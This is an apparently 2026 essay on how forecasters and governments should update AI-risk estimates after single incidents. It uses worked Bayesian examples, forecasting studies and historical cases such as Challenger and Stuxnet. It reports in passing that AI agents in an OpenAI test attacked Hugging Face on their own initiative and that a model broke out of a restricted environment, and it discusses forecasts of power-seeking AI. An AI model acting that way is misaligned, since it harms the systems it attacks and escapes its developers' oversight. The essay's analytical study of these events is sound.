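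For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then to name earlier events that were reasonably likely and would change that estimate. Question writers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions with rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

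The researchers scored each question by the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. With uncertainty measured as

u(p) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

the share for an event c and final outcome U is

1 − [P(c) × u(P(U | c)) + P(not c) × u(P(U | not c))] / u(P(U))

The score is high only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot. The superforecaster with the hundredfold update had an unusually high score of 25%. In the main comparison of 15 questions, only two averaged above 2% among the superforecasters, so the group did not expect to learn much from any one event. The sample was too small to show which question was best, but the questions due to be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

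One of the questions closely resembles what happened in July 2026. It asks whether, by 2050, developers will have to disable or destroy an AI that cost over $5 million after it seeks power, for example by hacking or infiltrating important systems. The superforecasters gave this a 38% chance on average, and a group of experts worried about AI gave it 54%. The experts expected such an event to multiply their estimated probability of extinction by 1.4, which would take someone at their average of 17% to about 24%. Whether the attack on Hugging Face counts depends on what the research model cost and on whether OpenAI deactivated it to stop it. Even if the attack does count, the answers apply equally to an event in 2026 and one in 2049, which is a weakness because an early event is probably more worrying. A better question would have asked about several dates.

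*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from another of the institute's projects, shows why such records are useful in an argument. The sceptics in that project were mostly unmoved by theory but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. Unless they put a number on that change in advance, they can dismiss any later demonstration as too small, and their opponents can insist that any demonstration is enough. In August 2024 the institute opened four of its conditional questions to the public on the forecasting website Metaculus (*Conditional Trees*, 2024).

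The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. By the first calculation, a person who gave exactly those answers can't have thought AI had more than a 20% chance (0.3 / 1.5) of matching the team in time. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

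By their own numbers, many of the experts should then have raised their estimate about fivefold. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 forecasters and experts. Their median estimate was 0.3% for a similar but slightly broader kind of outbreak, which suggests that the higher estimate was not widely adopted. The two groups were not the same, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update as they had said they would. People may update less than they say they will, or they may have decided that a written test reveals little about laboratory work.

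The same 77 people predicted the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group would complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, and because the forecasters had written down their predictions, they could not later claim to have expected this result. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

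Parry and colleagues also asked what people would conclude if a repeat of the trial with newer models went differently. The median estimate of the chance of an outbreak was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% did. Recording estimates for several possible results is more useful than using a single yes-or-no condition, because real events rarely match a condition exactly. For hacking, a forecaster could write down what they would conclude if agents broke into a poorly defended start-up, an ordinary company or a major bank.

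Forecasters can also use conditional forecasts to turn an update about AI progress into one about harm. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed about a month before the attack, the median expert predicted that Americans would report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress was slow, and $70 billion if it was rapid. Suppose those are the only two possibilities, and an incident raises a forecaster's probability of rapid progress from 30% to 35%. Their expected loss then rises from about $53.2 billion to $54.4 billion. This calculation is approximate because it treats medians as averages, but it shows that a five-point update about AI progress needn't change expected losses much.

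### The attack on Hugging Face, step by step

A forecaster can combine these calculations in six steps:

1. Write the claim so that someone could check it later, and record the probability from the day before the news.
2. Estimate how likely the event was, given the number of attempts and the chance of hearing about it, and work out the ceiling.
3. Identify the minimum ability the event required, and how likely that ability already was.
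4. Estimate how much likelier the event was at higher levels of ability, leaving out whatever the same model's test scores had already shown.
5. Change the estimated level, but change the growth rate only if there are comparable observations from other dates.
6. Repeat with different values for the doubtful numbers, and report a range.

**Autonomous hacking.** The claim is that by the end of 2026 the best AI system, with safeguards off, will be able to break into a well-defended company more often than not. Suppose the forecaster had followed the tests and gave this a 30% chance on 20 July. They would also have given a 40% chance that the public would learn that year of a break-in by agents during a test. The ceiling is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, which is too high to limit the update. The attack required only the lower ability L, which they already thought 95% likely, so the third step raises their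 forecast to 32%.

For the fourth step, suppose the attack was 1.2 times as likely if models had reached the higher level. The ratio is close to 1 because Greenblatt and his fellow investigators report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which gave even a less capable model many chances. The ratio also leaves out the scores the forecaster had already counted. This brings the forecast to 36%, and ratios from 1 to 1.5 give a range of 32% to 41%. The forecaster who had not followed the tests goes from 10% to 29%, with a range of 25% to 33%. The gap between the two forecasters shrinks from 20 percentage points to 7.

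These figures assume that no person helped the agents, that a system below L could not have carried out the attack, and that the forecaster remembers their earlier probabilities accurately. The growth rate stays the same because there is no comparable earlier case from which to measure how quickly agents have been getting better at attacking real companies.

**The date of automated coding.** In the simplest model from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes programmers 2 times as fast today, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20 times. The time remaining is

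5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

which, counted from August 2026, gives about May 2028.

The attack measures none of those three inputs. It could still matter indirectly if being ahead of trend in hacking is a sign of being ahead in coding. Suppose the attack suggested a 12-month lead with a standard error of nine months, and half of any lead in hacking carries over to coding. The forecaster with good benchmarks, whose estimate of hacking moved by 1.2 months, should bring the date of automated coding forward by 0.6 months. If they also assumed the gain was growing 5% faster, the date would come forward by a little over a month and a half in total. The forecaster without benchmarks should bring the date forward by nearly four months, although looking up evidence about coding would help them more.

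A measurement of coding itself could easily have a larger effect. If a good study found that AI already made programmers 3 times as fast, the gain above 1 would be 2 instead of 1. That is one doubling, so the date would come forward by five months. The agents' teamwork is the most plausible reason to give the attack more weight, since a company could put hundreds of cooperating agents to work on its code. But if those agents made programming much faster, the change should show up in measurements of programmers' speed. The August forecast, published less than four weeks after OpenAI's announcement, relied on direct evidence of this kind and hardly changed the date.

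All of these likelihoods are guesses, and guesses can be unstable. Seven of the superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* gave a second estimate of extinction risk months after the first. Two had raised theirs about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether events or thinking through the scenarios had changed their minds. Every hypothesis under consideration may also be wrong, which better guesses can't fix. The boldest of the AI Futures Project's August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the project later inferred from METR's report. The project responded by updating its model and looking for mistakes in it.

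A forecaster who doesn't trust their likelihoods can work backwards, dividing the new odds by the old odds to get the likelihood ratio that an update implies. Moving from 5% to 50% implies that the incident is 19 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Few people could say whether the right ratio is 1.2 or 1.5, but many could say whether it is closer to 2 or to 19. Raising the hacking forecast from 30% to 80% after the attack on Hugging Face would take a ratio of about 9. The forecaster would then have to explain why the attack was nine times as likely if models could usually beat good defences as if they couldn't, even though tens of thousands of agents were running and the tests had already shown most of the skills involved.

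## How forecasters have reacted to single events

Most people who hear about an incident judge by feel how much it matters, rather than multiplying odds. Researchers have found that people who judge this way tend to make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. AI forecasters have only a short record, but so far they have more often made too little of strong evidence.

### Weak and strong evidence

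The economists Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler documented both errors in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In their simplest experiments, participants saw a card from one of two decks, knew what each deck contained, and estimated the chance that the card came from a particular deck. The economists compared each estimate with the correct answer from Bayes' rule. Participants revised their estimates too much when the decks were nearly alike and too little when the decks were very different. The economists found the same pattern in a more realistic experiment, in sports betting and in financial markets.

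Augenblick and his colleagues explain this by supposing that people know which way to move but only roughly how far, so their updates drift towards a middling size. A simple formula with this property is

perceived log ratio = k × (true log ratio)^b

where the log ratio is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and b is less than 1. The table uses k = 0.9 and b = 0.75 as an illustration, for a forecaster who starts at 30%.

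| True likelihood ratio | Perceived ratio | Correct new forecast | Actual new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.10 | 31% | 32% |
| 1.2 | 1.29 | 34% | 36% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 56% | 53% |
| 20 | 7.8 | 90% | 77% |

This forecaster moves about twice as far as they should on the weakest evidence, but the resulting error is only one percentage point. They move too little on the strongest evidence, and that error is 13 percentage points.

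For someone who had followed the hacking tests, a reasonable likelihood ratio for the attack on Hugging Face was about 1.2, so one would expect forecasters to over-react slightly. A long run of benchmark results that all support the same conclusion can have a much larger combined ratio, and forecasters usually change their forecasts too little in response.

How people learn about a rare event also affects the weight they give it. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev offered people a choice between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points. Of the participants who read a description of the odds, 48% took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who had to discover the odds by pressing buttons and watching the results.

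Much of the difference came from small samples. Participants typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, seven or eight per option. An outcome with a 10% probability has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of never appearing in seven tries. As a result, many participants did not know the prize existed.

A newspaper reader who knows rogue agents only from vivid descriptions may overestimate the risk they pose. A programmer who has run agents every day for a year and never seen one attack anybody may underestimate it.

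### Flood insurance after a flood

American homeowners decide every year whether to buy flood insurance, so their purchases show how seriously they take the risk over time. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) compared purchases before and after hundreds of large floods between 1990 and 2007. The government sets the premiums and does not raise them for a community that has just had a flood, so a change in purchases is reasonable evidence that homeowners have changed their beliefs about the risk.

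The number of insurance policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a flood and peaked the year after at 9% above its earlier level. In a town with 100 insured households, that would mean about nine more. The number then declined, and after nine years the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Most of these communities had decades of flood records and detailed maps of the areas at risk, so one more flood added little information. Other details suggest that people were reacting to the event and not to what it revealed. Floods that caused less expensive damage had the same effect as those that caused more. Purchases also rose in places that stayed dry but received the same local television news. The increase there was about a third as large as in the flooded places, whether or not the two had similar flood histories.

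Gallagher found that homeowners might behave this way if they gave more weight to recent floods, but not if they used the whole 50-year record. One of the Fukushima models similarly gave less weight to older experience. Older floods may count for less because people forget them or because new residents never learn about them. The evidence on newcomers is mixed. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, but counties with many new arrivals did not have a larger initial jump.

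An over-reaction can still bring people closer to the right answer. Economists generally think that too few Americans have flood insurance. If they are right, the gradual decline in coverage after a flood may be a worse mistake than the initial jump. But premiums were 30–40% above expected damage for most homeowners, so some of the new buyers may have been better off without a policy.

AI forecasters face the same two risks. Someone who raises a forecast after an incident should write down the reason, so that they don't gradually lower the forecast again during an uneventful year while the reason still holds.

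### How accurate forecasters update

Forecasting tournaments are a better guide to what skilled people do, because the organisers score every answer. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who answered geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. The 481 questions typically stayed open for about three months, and participants could change their answers at any time.

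The average participant made two forecasts per question, and each change moved the probability by 20 percentage points. After earning that title, superforecasters, the top 2% each season, made 5.1 forecasts per question and moved the probability by 11 points at a time. They were then working in teams, which may account for some of the difference. Among people who worked alone, though, those who made small, frequent changes still scored about half a standard deviation better than average, and those who made large, infrequent ones scored about half a standard deviation worse.

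People who made small changes mostly had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that making smaller changes would make other forecasters more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's forecasts with each change up to 30% smaller or larger. Making the changes 20–30% larger improved the final scores by only 0.3%, which suggests that participants reacted slightly too little on average.

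Participants in the forecasting tournament who updated often were no more accurate than others at the start of a question, but they were considerably more accurate by the end. An AI forecaster who revises after every new set of test results gets the same benefit, and has less to revise when an incident happens. The analogy is imperfect because the tournament's participants learned their scores within months, while someone forecasting AI in 2035 gets no feedback for years.

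### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. It was the 25th shuttle flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. He observed that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

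Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, and on several earlier flights the gas had eroded them. NASA's engineers had not designed the rings to erode at all, but when the gas eroded one a third of the way through, some officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the erosion showed something was wrong, and that its limited depth did not make the design safe. The managers had reacted to these warnings much as people did in the near-miss experiments: they took each safe return as a reason to relax.

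They also had evidence that cold was dangerous. The evening before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in near-freezing weather. In the discussion that followed, people left out the flights without O-ring damage. They compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage, which included both warm and cool days, and saw no clear pattern.

The commission put the flights without damage back into the analysis. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is 35 in 10,626, or 0.3%. So the complete record gave NASA strong evidence before the disaster that O-ring damage was more likely in the cold.

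How much the loss should have moved each estimate depends on how firmly people held it. Suppose we use the gamma-Poisson method applied earlier to break-ins, and the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 just before the launch had a shape of 0.5 and an exposure of 50 flights. After one flight and one loss, their estimate becomes 1.5 / 51, or 1 in 34. The managers' estimate, with a shape of 0.5 and an exposure of 50,000 flights, becomes 1.5 / 50,001, or about 1 in 33,000.

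That answer is absurd after a loss on the 25th flight. The calculation allows for doubt about the exact rate but not for the possibility that the managers' whole analysis was wrong. Suppose instead that a manager had given the engineers' figure a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right and otherwise believed the risk was 1 in 100,000. A loss is 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure (0.01 / 0.00001), so the odds that the engineers were right rise from 1:999 to about even. The manager's estimate of the risk per flight rises from about 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 200.

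| View before the launch | Risk before | Risk after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 in 100 | 1 in 34 | 3 times |
| Manager with no doubt about the analysis | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 3 times |
| Manager with slight doubt | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200 | 250 times |

The managers therefore needed to make a huge update, but only because their earlier estimate had been so poor. The same is true of anyone who was certain in June 2026 that AI agents would never attack a company on their own initiative.

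Even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 turned out to be optimistic. In 2011 NASA analysts took a detailed model of the shuttle's risks, added back hazards that the agency had since fixed, and put the risk on the early flights at about 1 in 10. Only a study of the shuttle's parts could separate the two figures, because the flight record fits both about equally well. The chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is 0.99^24 × 0.01, or 0.79%, if the risk is 1 in 100, and 0.9^24 × 0.1, or 0.80%, if the risk is 1 in 10.

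### How well AI forecasters predicted the trends

The best record of scored AI forecasts comes from a survey at the start of 2025, in which 421 people predicted the year-end values of several measures. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the survey's organisers.

| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
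| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top US problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting values for software and mathematics were out of date almost at once, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the scores to 71.7% and 24%. Most of the benchmark forecasts were good, with hacking the main exception. Some participants hadn't extended the trend in hacking scores. Others expected companies not to disclose high scores, because these would attract scrutiny.

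The revenue forecast would have been too low even if participants had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion. Threefold growth, the top of the range that many of them had in mind, would have brought the forecast to only $19.2 billion. Their forecast was too low even though half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

Some forecasters overestimated how strongly the public would react to events, expecting job losses and safety worries to make concern about AI soar. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, says that the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's older scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, while its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. A forecaster who is good at predicting what models can do may therefore be much worse at predicting how people will respond to an incident.

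Forecasters in a longer-running tournament also under-reacted to trends. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 tournament questions that had closed by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both groups had underestimated AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers the same people gave in summer 2025 and in April and May 2026. Both times, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, 8 of a century and 9 of a millennium. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and 74% of respondents stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Claude Mythos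 Preview was announced during those nine months.

Small changes to a forecast aren't necessarily too small, but the median answer to another question in the same survey was probably too low. Panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, but METR's measurements had recently been doubling about every four months, a rate that would bring the figure to about 6.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

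### Revisions to AI timelines

Ajeya Cotra quickly revised her forecast for 2026 because of test results. On 14 January, when the best model's 50% time horizon as measured by METR was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra then raised her guess to over 100 hours and explained why in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

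This was a very large change. If her January uncertainty followed a bell curve on a scale of doublings, she had given only about a 1% chance to a time horizon of more than 100 hours. The time horizon had to double about every five months to get from 5 hours to 24, but about every three months to get from 12 hours to 100 in the remaining ten months.

METR's estimate was also rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so on its own it didn't justify such a change. Cotra also changed her forecast because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and because agents had already completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks. She argued that people can split long projects into shorter pieces, so an AI that manages an 80-hour task might manage much longer ones too. Nobody is likely to be able to score the new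 forecast, because METR has too few long tasks.

Her forecast of the most important outcome hardly changed. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but after the February result she again thought 10% was about right. A benchmark forecast can increase fourfold without changing a broader forecast, because research also takes judgment and creativity that the benchmark doesn't measure.

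Other forecasters also moved their dates later and then earlier during the same period. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks several people's forecasts of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. Over 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved back to late 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland's to early 2032, partly because progress seemed slower than expected. In April 2026, both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier because METR's time horizons were growing faster and the latest coding agents had impressed them.

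A second post by FutureSearch (2026) reports that nearly everyone it tracked pushed back their dates for human-level AI during 2025, and that everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These forecasters were looking at much the same evidence and reading one another, so their agreement is closer to a few independent judgments than to a dozen.

A reversal like this could mean that forecasters had over-reacted to a slow year. Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test for probability forecasts that can detect over-reaction of this kind. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule,

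average sum of squared changes = average fall in p(1 − p)

where p is the forecast and p(1 − p) measures its uncertainty. The equation holds because a sound forecast's average next value is its present value. If p₀ is the forecast now and p₁ the next one, the average of (p₁ − p₀)² is the average of p₁² minus p₀², and the average fall in p(1 − p) comes to the same amount.

Suppose a forecaster raises a probability from 30% to 60% after an incident and returns to 30% a year later. The squared changes add up to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, but the uncertainty is 0.21 both before and after, so it hasn't fallen. One such reversal can be justified, but a forecaster who keeps making them is changing the forecast too much. The test doesn't apply directly to the published medians for AI timelines, because they are dates rather than probabilities, but it would work on a series of answers to one fixed question,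 such as the chance of human-level AI by 2030.

The same FutureSearch post contains the clearest example of dramatic events moving a date. Its author moved a forecast for superhuman programmers from 2032 to 2031 after comparing the news with the scenario *AI 2027*. The parallels included a quarrel between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. In another, Mythos Preview broke out of a restricted environment, which researchers had told it to try to do, and emailed one of them. The quarrel has almost no bearing on when AI will write software better than people, and the author admitted that it is hard to score a story for accuracy. Still, this one-year change was smaller than the changes Kokotajlo and Lifland made because of trends.

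### Forecasts after the attack on Hugging Face

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast moved its dates only slightly earlier and does not mention the attack on Hugging Face. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the result, the reply was no, because the forecast already assumes that stronger models will keep arriving every few months.

The project also tried not to let one model distort its estimate of the growth rate. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast at coding at first and 4 times as fast seven months later. The speed gained from AI had therefore grown 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3 times their speed without it, doubling about every two months. But Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, so the forecasters treated it as if it had come out later, when the trend would have reached that level. This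 lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

It was reasonable for a forecast about automated coding to leave out the attack. The omission doesn't show how the same people changed their forecasts of hacking or of AI acting against its developers, where the attack was more relevant. Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" on Planned Obsolescence, but she was mostly worried about what agents are inclined to do.

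Most of the other published forecasts were made too early to show a reaction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on LEAP's tenth survey, which closed on 7 July, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), a review of that year's evidence on human-level AI, dates from 3 July. No one seems to have published a comparison of the same people's forecasts, or of prices in a prediction market with a suitable question, from just before and just after the attack.

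The scored evidence therefore suggests that AI forecasters have erred more by under-reacting to trends than by over-reacting to incidents. This evidence is lopsided, though, because researchers have scored many forecasts about benchmarks and revenue, where under-reaction makes the forecast too low, but hardly any made in the week after a frightening event, when one would expect over-reaction. The errors also haven't all been in one direction, since forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified and may have made too much of the slow months of 2025.

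Experts can disagree about which way the same event should move a forecast. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Some panelists thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview showed that models had become dangerous enough for governments to act soon. Others argued that governments had less need to act if companies were holding models back voluntarily. The average forecast could stay the same even if both groups changed their forecasts a lot, so a study of reactions to incidents has to track individual forecasters.

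The same survey could serve as the baseline for such a study. Experts gave a median 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. The attack on Hugging Face was far below that threshold, so it could change these forecasts only as evidence about later events. If the attack was 1.2 times as likely in a world where such an event will happen as in one where it won't, an expert at 62% should move to 66%. An expert who moved from 62% to 85% would be treating the attack as about 3.5 times as likely.

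## How governments have reacted to single events

A government can be right to change its policy a great deal after an event that barely changes the probability of a disaster. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance each year of a cyberattack that costs $10 billion, and that a monitoring programme costing $30 million a year would prevent a quarter of such attacks. The programme is worth its cost if

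p × L × r > C

where p is the yearly probability of the attack, L the loss, r the share of attacks the programme would prevent and C its cost. At 1%, the expected saving is $25 million a year, so the officials should decline. If an incident raises their estimate to 1.5%, the saving rises to $37.5 million and they should pay for the whole programme. Half a percentage point has taken the right level of spending from nothing to $30 million.

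An incident can also justify action without changing p. If it reveals that nobody was reading the security alerts, monitoring may prevent more attacks than officials had assumed. With p still at 1%, the programme is worthwhile if r is above 30%.

A large response is therefore not necessarily an over-reaction. To judge one, we have to compare its downsides with the benefits that officials could reasonably have expected at the time. We can then consider what people learned later, but with some care, because a sensible precaution against a 1% risk will usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

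### How an event becomes a policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare events that do harm or suggest greater harm to come, and that officials and the public hear about at almost the same time. He compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their political effect depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use them. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act within 18 months of the tanker Exxon Valdez running aground in 1989. Laws passed after an event were often under debate before it, so they may be weak evidence of what officials learned from it.

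In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how public alarm can grow without new evidence. In an availability cascade, people find a danger more plausible because they keep hearing about it, and they make it more plausible to others by repeating it. Some people treat others' concern as evidence, while others express concern to protect their reputations. A cascade can start from a true report, so the danger may still be real.

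### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He had misjudged how fast it would spread, and it infected the same machines repeatedly until many were too slow to use. News reports put the number of infected computers at 6,000. Morris's friend Paul Graham has said he was present when people came up with that figure, after someone guessed that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. The US General Accounting Office cited estimates of the cost ranging from $100,000 to $10 million.

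Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency paid for a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, the first of its kind. The case for it hardly depended on the damage figure, because the worm had exposed a weakness in communication that would have been just as real if it had reached only 600 machines. Programmers had worked out how to stop the worm within about a day, but they had no agreed way to tell everyone else, and some sites had disconnected from the network that carried the instructions.

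CERT was also cheap, and the government could have closed it after a quiet year. But the number of incidents it counted rose from 252 in 1990 to 137,529 in 2003. CERT then stopped publishing the number because automated attacks had made it meaningless. Part of the increase must have come from having somewhere to report incidents, but few people would now call creating the team an over-reaction.

### Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor"

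In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US defense secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. No such attack happened in the 21 years between the warnings, which by the rule of three excludes only rates above about one every seven years. Someone who thought such an attack might come once in 30 years therefore had little reason to change their mind, although anyone who had called it imminent in 1991 was wrong.

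The phrase's worse problem is that it gives no date or threshold, so nobody can score it. It may also have directed attention to the wrong kind of attack. The 2017 NotPetya attack was one of the most expensive cyberattacks ever, but it looked nothing like Pearl Harbor. Malicious software spread around the world from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

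Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, came closer to the kind of attack people had feared. It destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant, probably about 1,000, by making them spin until they broke. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said somebody had "crossed the Rubicon", and many commentators concluded that small states and criminal groups would soon wreck power stations.

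Jon Lindsay drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), arguing that attacks as difficult as Stuxnet favour strong states over weak ones. The attackers had needed years of work, detailed intelligence about one plant and probably centrifuges of their own to practise on. The attack set Iran back only temporarily, and Iran went on to enrich more uranium than before.

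The two sides agreed on most of the facts but were arguing about different claims. Stuxnet proved that software can destroy machinery, but it was evidence against the claim that small groups could build such software. Suppose there was only a 20% chance that the first known case would be the work of leading states if small groups could build these weapons, and a 90% chance if they couldn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22, so someone who had put the probability that small groups could build them at 40% should have lowered it to 13%.

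Lindsay's argument depends on expert labour being scarce, so it weakens as AI models become able to do more of that work. The models would still need information about how a particular plant operates.

### SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Five days later, while drivers were queueing for petrol, President Biden signed a major executive order on cybersecurity. Given the timing, it was natural to assume that the attack had prompted the order.

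Officials had already been drafting the order for months in response to the hack of SolarWinds, a company whose network-management software was widely used in government. In December 2020, investigators had discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in one of the software's updates. About 18,000 customers had installed the update, and the attackers broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

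The order's contents also fit SolarWinds much better than Colonial Pipeline. Most of it covers software the federal government buys and networks it runs, and it instructed a new review board to start with the SolarWinds case. Little of it would have helped a private pipeline company whose attackers logged in with a stolen password. The response to Colonial Pipeline came later that month, when the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks. Colonial probably drew more attention to Biden's order and may have hastened the signing, but it did not determine the order's contents.

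The order now looks like a reasonable response that officials carried out unevenly. It introduced stricter security rules for federal suppliers, but the review board first examined a different flaw and never published a report on SolarWinds.

### The warning at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. It took about 20 minutes for someone to realise the valve was open and close off the line. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the mistake did not damage its core.

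Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, saw that the outcome had depended on luck. In February 1978 he wrote a memo warning that the same mistake at full power could have damaged the fuel, and asked the company to send its customers new instructions. Colleagues raised questions about his proposal, nobody answered them, and the company did not send the instructions.

On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another reactor designed by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators made the same mistake, this time at 97% power. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

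Ignored warnings look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time. A later review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed 169 events at American plants between 1969 and 1979 that could have been steps towards a severe accident, and only one of them, Three Mile Island, ended in a meltdown. The earlier incident at Davis-Besse is famous because Three Mile Island followed it. Shutting down every similar plant after each such event would have been enormously expensive and had very little benefit.

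But Dunn was asking for a letter. At a cost of $100,000 to write and check, it would have been worthwhile even if it reduced the chance of a $1 billion accident by only 1 in 10,000. His company needed to notice that trained operators had misunderstood their instruments in a way that others could easily repeat, but it didn't need to raise its estimate of the accident rate by much.

### Germany's nuclear exit

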